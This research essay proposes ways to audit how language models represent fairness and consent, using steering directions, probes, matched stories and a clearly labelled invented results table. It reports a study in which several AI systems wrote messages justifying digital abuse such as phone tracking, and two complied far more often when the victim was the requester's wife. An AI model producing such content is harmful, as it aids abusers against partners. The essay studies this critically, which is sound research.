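The fairness direction that Yu and colleagues extracted could be a blend of equality and proportionality, because their 217 fairness scenarios form a single category. To measure the effect of steering, they used the questionnaire from *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, which scores equality and proportionality separately, but they averaged the two scores. The average would not change if steering raised one score and lowered the other by the same amount. In three of their four Llama models, the direction reversed at some layers, so that posts about fairness scored lower than posts about social conventions. A blend might explain the reversal, but so might a difference between the scenarios and the posts.

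Reblitz-Richardson also treats fairness as a single category, contrasted with cheating. At layer 7, the fairness direction was closer to loyalty and authority (cosines of 0.29) than to care (0.26) or sanctity (0.20). Yu and colleagues also usually found fairness closer to authority than to care, so the models' concept of fairness may include a good deal of rule-following. The examples could have introduced this association, because cheating usually breaks a rule. Abootorabi and colleagues extracted separate directions for equality and proportionality, but they did so to compare the directions' angles with moral foundations theory.

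More direct evidence comes from the dictator game, an economic experiment in which one player receives 100 units of money and decides how much to give to a stranger. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, had the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B play it. The model gave away 46.4% on average, compared with about 28% for people in earlier experiments. Changing one word in the prompt to make the player generous raised the share to 49.1%, and changing it to make the player selfish lowered the share to 22.1%.

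They then selected the 2,048 sparse autoencoder features that differed most between the generous and selfish prompts. Of those that promote words about strategy, about a third favour words such as "split" and "equal", and the rest favour words such as "zero" and "minimal". They took the features that were more active on reasoning tasks than on quick associations and, under the generous prompt, set them to their values from the selfish prompt. Giving fell by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for an equally large random set of the other selected features. A steering vector built from the features also raised the average investment in a different game, about trust, from 16.4% to 43.2%. It hardly changed the answers to three numerical puzzles, so it doesn't simply push numbers up.

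These features clearly affect how Llama shares money, but they may represent generosity instead of fairness. Nobody earned the 100 units, so a generous player and a fair one would both give about half. If the first player had earned the money, an even split would still be fair under a standard of equality, but under proportionality that player could keep it. Repeating the experiment with earned money would show which standard the features match.

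Emotion may matter more when a model judges somebody else's unfairness. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, features that promote emotional words had little effect on giving. But *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found that models deciding whether to pay to punish an unfair split gave more weight to emotion than to cost, whereas people balanced fairness against cost. The tasks and models differ, so the two results are compatible.

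Other studies compare models' divisions with people's. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among others, found that models more often chose envy-free divisions, where nobody prefers another person's share. People cared more about equitability, where everyone values their own share equally. Unless told to be fair, the models tended to maximize total benefit. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared a broad set of models with people on matched scenarios. The models preferred stricter fairness constraints but also behaved more selfishly than people did, and their judgments depended on how the information was framed. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) raises the same concern about the wording of dictator games. An audit therefore needs several wordings of every question.

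### Dividing pay and aid

To audit fairness, one would extract separate directions for equality and proportionality, then ask the model to rate divisions of pay and aid. When two workers contribute equally, equal pay meets both standards, and the model should rate it highly. When one does 70% of the work, equal pay is no longer proportional. Most people would probably accept unequal pay in that case, but few would give a flooded household more aid because it had paid more tax. Fair aid also depends on need, which neither direction represents, so the households should have the same needs at first.

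Suppose the model rates equal shares highest for both pay and aid. Its concept of fairness may consist mostly of equality, or the model may be responding to the word "equal". To test this, the auditor can describe the same division by its amounts ("each received 50 dollars") and add the word where it is irrelevant ("two workers of equal height"). If the rating depends on the amounts and not the word, the word is not the cause. If the word changes the rating of an identical division, it is having an effect that no standard of fairness would justify. But an auditor who calls the preference for equal pay itself a fault is taking a side in a moral dispute.

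To test whether a model's concept of fairness includes procedure, an auditor can compare two cases with the same outcome. Two people want the only ticket to a concert, and one of them gets it, either by a coin toss or because the organizer likes him. Only the coin toss gives both people an equal chance. If the model rates the two cases as equally fair, its concept of fairness covers outcomes but leaves out procedure. The concept would then be missing a part, which is a different fault from contamination.

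### What makes consent valid

Writers on medical ethics usually require four conditions for valid consent, and similar conditions apply to sex, contracts and personal data:

- Capacity: the person is able to understand the decision and make it. A sedated patient isn't.
- Information: the person knows what they are agreeing to, including the main risks.
- Voluntariness: nobody has forced or threatened them.
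- Communication: they have expressed agreement to this particular act, in words or otherwise.

Consent is invalid if any one of these conditions fails. Philosophers dispute the fourth, that the person must give a sign of consent, because some regard consent as a state of mind that words only report. On that view, someone who wanted an act but gave no sign still consented to it. An auditor has to choose between these views, and the audit described here requires a sign.

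People also disagree about which lies invalidate consent. In an experiment by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers, a customer buys a product only to earn points for a trip. The clerk lies either about what the product is or about whether it earns points. Participants thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer (6.31 versus 5.46 on a seven-point scale), but they also thought the customer consented more in that case (4.72 versus 3.68). The usual legal view is that a lie about something important to the buyer invalidates consent, so lawyers and ordinary people would grade a model's judgments about consent differently.

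### What researchers have found about consent in models

*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) repeated Sommers's experiment with eight models, each playing 202 invented people. On average, the models also judged the lie about points as more important (6.41 against 5.00) and saw slightly more consent after it (2.42 against 2.08). Seven of the eight showed the human pattern for consent, but the models saw much less consent than people did in both cases. Arbel speculates that training after pretraining made them cautious. The models are too strict by ordinary people's standard but closer to the legal view.

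In another of Arbel's tests, a company promises a customer that there are no fees and then charges one that only the fine print mentions. All eight models gave their highest ratings to the likelihood that a court would enforce the fee, lower ratings to whether the customer had consented to it, and the lowest to its fairness. The models therefore distinguish between consent, fairness and legal force, at least in their answers.

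Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, asked six AI systems for messages that justify digital abuse, such as tracking someone's phone. They varied the relationship, the kind of abuse, the victim's earlier consent and how strongly the victim resisted. Four systems refused fewer than 1% of the requests. The other two, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused most. But in 300 matched pairs, they complied 4.4 and 10.8 times as often, respectively, when the victim was a partner ("my wife") as when she was a stranger or slight acquaintance.

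The models may treat marriage as implying consent, or they may have classified the requests about a partner as ordinary quarrels. Refusals can't show which, because a refusal is not a judgment about consent. Lyu and colleagues also drew the pairs mainly from kinds of request that had got through before, so the ratios don't describe requests in general.

No published study appears to have examined consent specifically inside a model, although large collections such as the 1,035 pairs of opposed concepts in *From Stories to Features* (2026) could include it. The closest work is on privacy. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) looked inside four open models for three factors that, in the theory they use, determine whether sharing information is appropriate: the type of information, who receives it, and the terms on which it is shared, such as explicit permission.

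They conclude that no single direction captures privacy, but one direction is enough to read much of the concept. The main axis of the differences between acceptable and unacceptable cases had an AUROC of only 0.43 on an independent benchmark, and three axes together reached 0.77. But their linear probe, which also scores texts along a single direction, reached up to 0.84, so the main axis was probably a poor choice of direction.

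The steering results are better evidence for using several directions. On another part of the benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B leaked private information in 24.1% of cases without steering. Steering along any one of the three factors raised this to between 53% and 63%, while steering along all three lowered it to 2.6%. Consent has four conditions, so an auditor should expect a similar result and extract a direction for each condition as well as one for overall validity.

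### Four suspects

The most obvious confound to check for is the words "yes" and "agree". They usually accompany consent in text, but someone who says yes under threat has not validly consented.

Legal and website boilerplate is another source of a model's concept of consent. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reproduces a consent form that fits information, voluntariness, a minimum age and a box marked "I agree to participate" into one short paragraph. A model trained on many such forms may treat their style as evidence of consent, even when a form is false.

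Sexual content might lower the score instead. News reports and fiction often mention consent because somebody violated it, so a model could associate sexual subjects with a lack of consent. In a 2021 experiment reported in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, a base model was asked why one needs consent. It described scenarios that it treated as rape, although the circumstances it gave would not by themselves make them rape, and it repeatedly made the person in them a woman.

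That answer suggests a fourth possible influence, the sex of the parties, and some evidence shows that it affects related judgments. *Surprising gender biases in GPT* (2024) asked GPT-4 whether it is acceptable to harass a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. On a seven-point scale, the average was 1 for a woman and 3.34 for a man. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) reports gaps of 5.35 and 4.5 points in two newer models, although both mostly answered "equal" to an open question about which harassment is worse. Asking models about their own bias doesn't reliably reveal it either. In *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026), models often changed their decision when the two parties swapped genders, while stating that gender had no influence. None of these studies concerns consent, so the effect of sex on consent judgments remains a hypothesis.

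### Designing the consent audit

The audit needs short stories from four settings: medicine, sex between adults, contracts and personal data. In one story, a dentist asks Maria whether to pull a tooth. In the valid version, the dentist has described the main risk, Maria's sedative has not yet taken effect, and her employer has said she will keep her job if she refuses. Three invalid versions each change one of these facts, so that the dentist has hidden the risk, the sedative has taken effect, or Maria will lose her job if she refuses. In a fourth, she is answering a question about whether she would like some water.

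Maria says yes in half of the versions and nods in the other half, so the word "yes" is equally common in valid and invalid cases. Each of the two parties can be a man or a woman. This gives 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 versions of each story, and 125 stories per setting would give 20,000 texts. Every version of a story ends with the same sentence, so the probe always reads the same last word.

The other two possible explanations, boilerplate and sexual content, need additional sets of examples. To test for boilerplate, the auditor rewrites the same facts as forms, including one that calls Maria's choice voluntary although she will lose her job if she refuses. Sexual content is harder to separate from the setting, but the auditor can compare a contract for nude modelling, which involves sexual content without a sexual encounter, with a contract for a portrait. The sexual stories don't need to be explicit.

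People and the model then rate how valid the consent was on a scale from 0 to 10. A yes-or-no question would be a mistake, because the model might just repeat the "yes" in the story. Both should also rate how clearly the person expressed agreement. Saying yes should raise that rating even under threat, and a model that doesn't distinguish agreement from valid consent has a more basic problem than contamination. The auditor should also record when the model refuses to answer. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) excluded refusals from its averages, but here they would probably be concentrated in the sexual stories, so dropping them would distort the comparison between settings.

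For the word "yes", the steps and their possible results are as follows. The same steps apply to the other suspects.

| Step | Supports the suspicion | Weakens or ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare ratings of the "yes" and nod versions | "Yes" raises the model's rating more than people's | The effects are equal within a narrow margin. This weakens the suspicion, since the model may correct a flawed concept before answering |
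| Extract a validity direction from the balanced stories | "Yes" versions still score higher | The difference disappears at every layer. This ends the suspicion about the direction, because the word was an extraction artefact |
| Train a probe on three settings and test it on the fourth | It fails mainly on pressured "yes" cases and valid nods | It does equally well on all cases, which weakens the suspicion |
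| Set the "yes" component to the same value in all texts | The extra effect of the word shrinks, and control directions don't shrink it | Nothing changes. This ends the suspicion if a new probe can no longer find the word, and otherwise settles nothing |
| Repeat the test on stories by other writers | The word again predicts errors in the expected direction | The effect is close to zero within a narrow margin, which limits the suspicion to the first set of stories |

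Between the second and third steps, the auditor could use a sparse autoencoder to find further suspects. The lack of a feature for "yes" would not show that the model doesn't represent it, because more specific features can absorb it. To test the effect of the parties' sex, the auditor also needs a gender direction. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) extracts one from sentences that reflect common gender stereotypes. In a consent audit, that direction might include stereotyped traits such as passivity, which could affect a judgment about pressure. The auditor would get a cleaner direction from versions of a story that differ only in names and pronouns.

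### An invented result

All the numbers in this table are invented. They are average validity ratings for stories in which the person is either free to refuse or under pressure. The last two columns show the model's ratings after the auditor sets the "yes" component to its midpoint, and after the auditor does the same to control directions.

| Case | People | Model | "Yes" component at midpoint | Control directions |
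|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, says yes | 9.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| Free, nods | 8.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Under pressure, says yes | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Under pressure, nods | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.6 |

For people, saying yes adds 0.5 points compared with a nod, which is reasonable because a nod is easier to misread. For the model, it adds 2.5 points, and the extra 2 are suspect. They disappear when the "yes" component is set to its midpoint, while changing control directions instead only reduces the 2.5-point effect to about 2.4. This is good evidence that the model relies on the word more than it should.

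The change made the errors the same for words and nods, at −1 for free choices and +2 for choices under pressure. An auditor who looked only at the average absolute error would miss this, because it is 1.5 both before and after the change. The remaining errors arise because pressure lowers people's ratings by 7 points but the model's by only 4, with or without the "yes" component. Removing that component therefore corrects the model's contaminated concept of consent, but the model still gives too little weight to voluntariness.

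### Practical limits

The number of stories determines how small an effect the audit can detect. If the difference between matched versions has a standard deviation σ across stories, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference δ at the usual 5% level is about

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

With σ = 2 and δ = 0.5, this gives about 125 stories, which is where the number per setting comes from. Detecting a difference of 0.5 between the effects in two settings would take about 250 stories in each. The 40 versions of one story don't count as 40 independent cases. Existing studies are much smaller. Reblitz-Richardson tested each foundation on at most 16 sentences, and notes that even a perfect score on 16 is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%.

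Human ratings cost more than running the model. Having ten people rate each of 20,000 texts would take 200,000 ratings, so the auditor would probably have people rate only a random tenth of the texts. The choice of raters can change the verdict. Arbel found that, on the hidden fee, five of the eight models were closer to ordinary people and three were closer to respondents from leading law schools. The auditor could report results for both groups and call a component a contaminant only if neither group would accept it.

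Different cultures may also need different standards. Atari and colleagues suggest that equality and proportionality may be more closely related in some societies than in others, and even their 25 populations included only people educated enough to complete an online survey. Laws on the age of sexual consent vary, and so do customs about whether a patient's family takes part in medical decisions. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) offers a way to test whether a model's answers change with the language. Its story is told in nine languages and names no country. A woman whose partner tracks her phone asks for help with a letter accepting blame. If a model judged such a case differently in Arabic and in English, the auditor would still have to find out whether speakers of the two languages do too.

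Outside researchers can compare ratings from ChatGPT or Claude, as Lyu and Arbel did, but the other steps require access to activations, so they can run those only on open models. If an open model and a closed one made the same errors on the same stories, researchers would have reason to suspect the same component in both, but only the closed model's developer could check.
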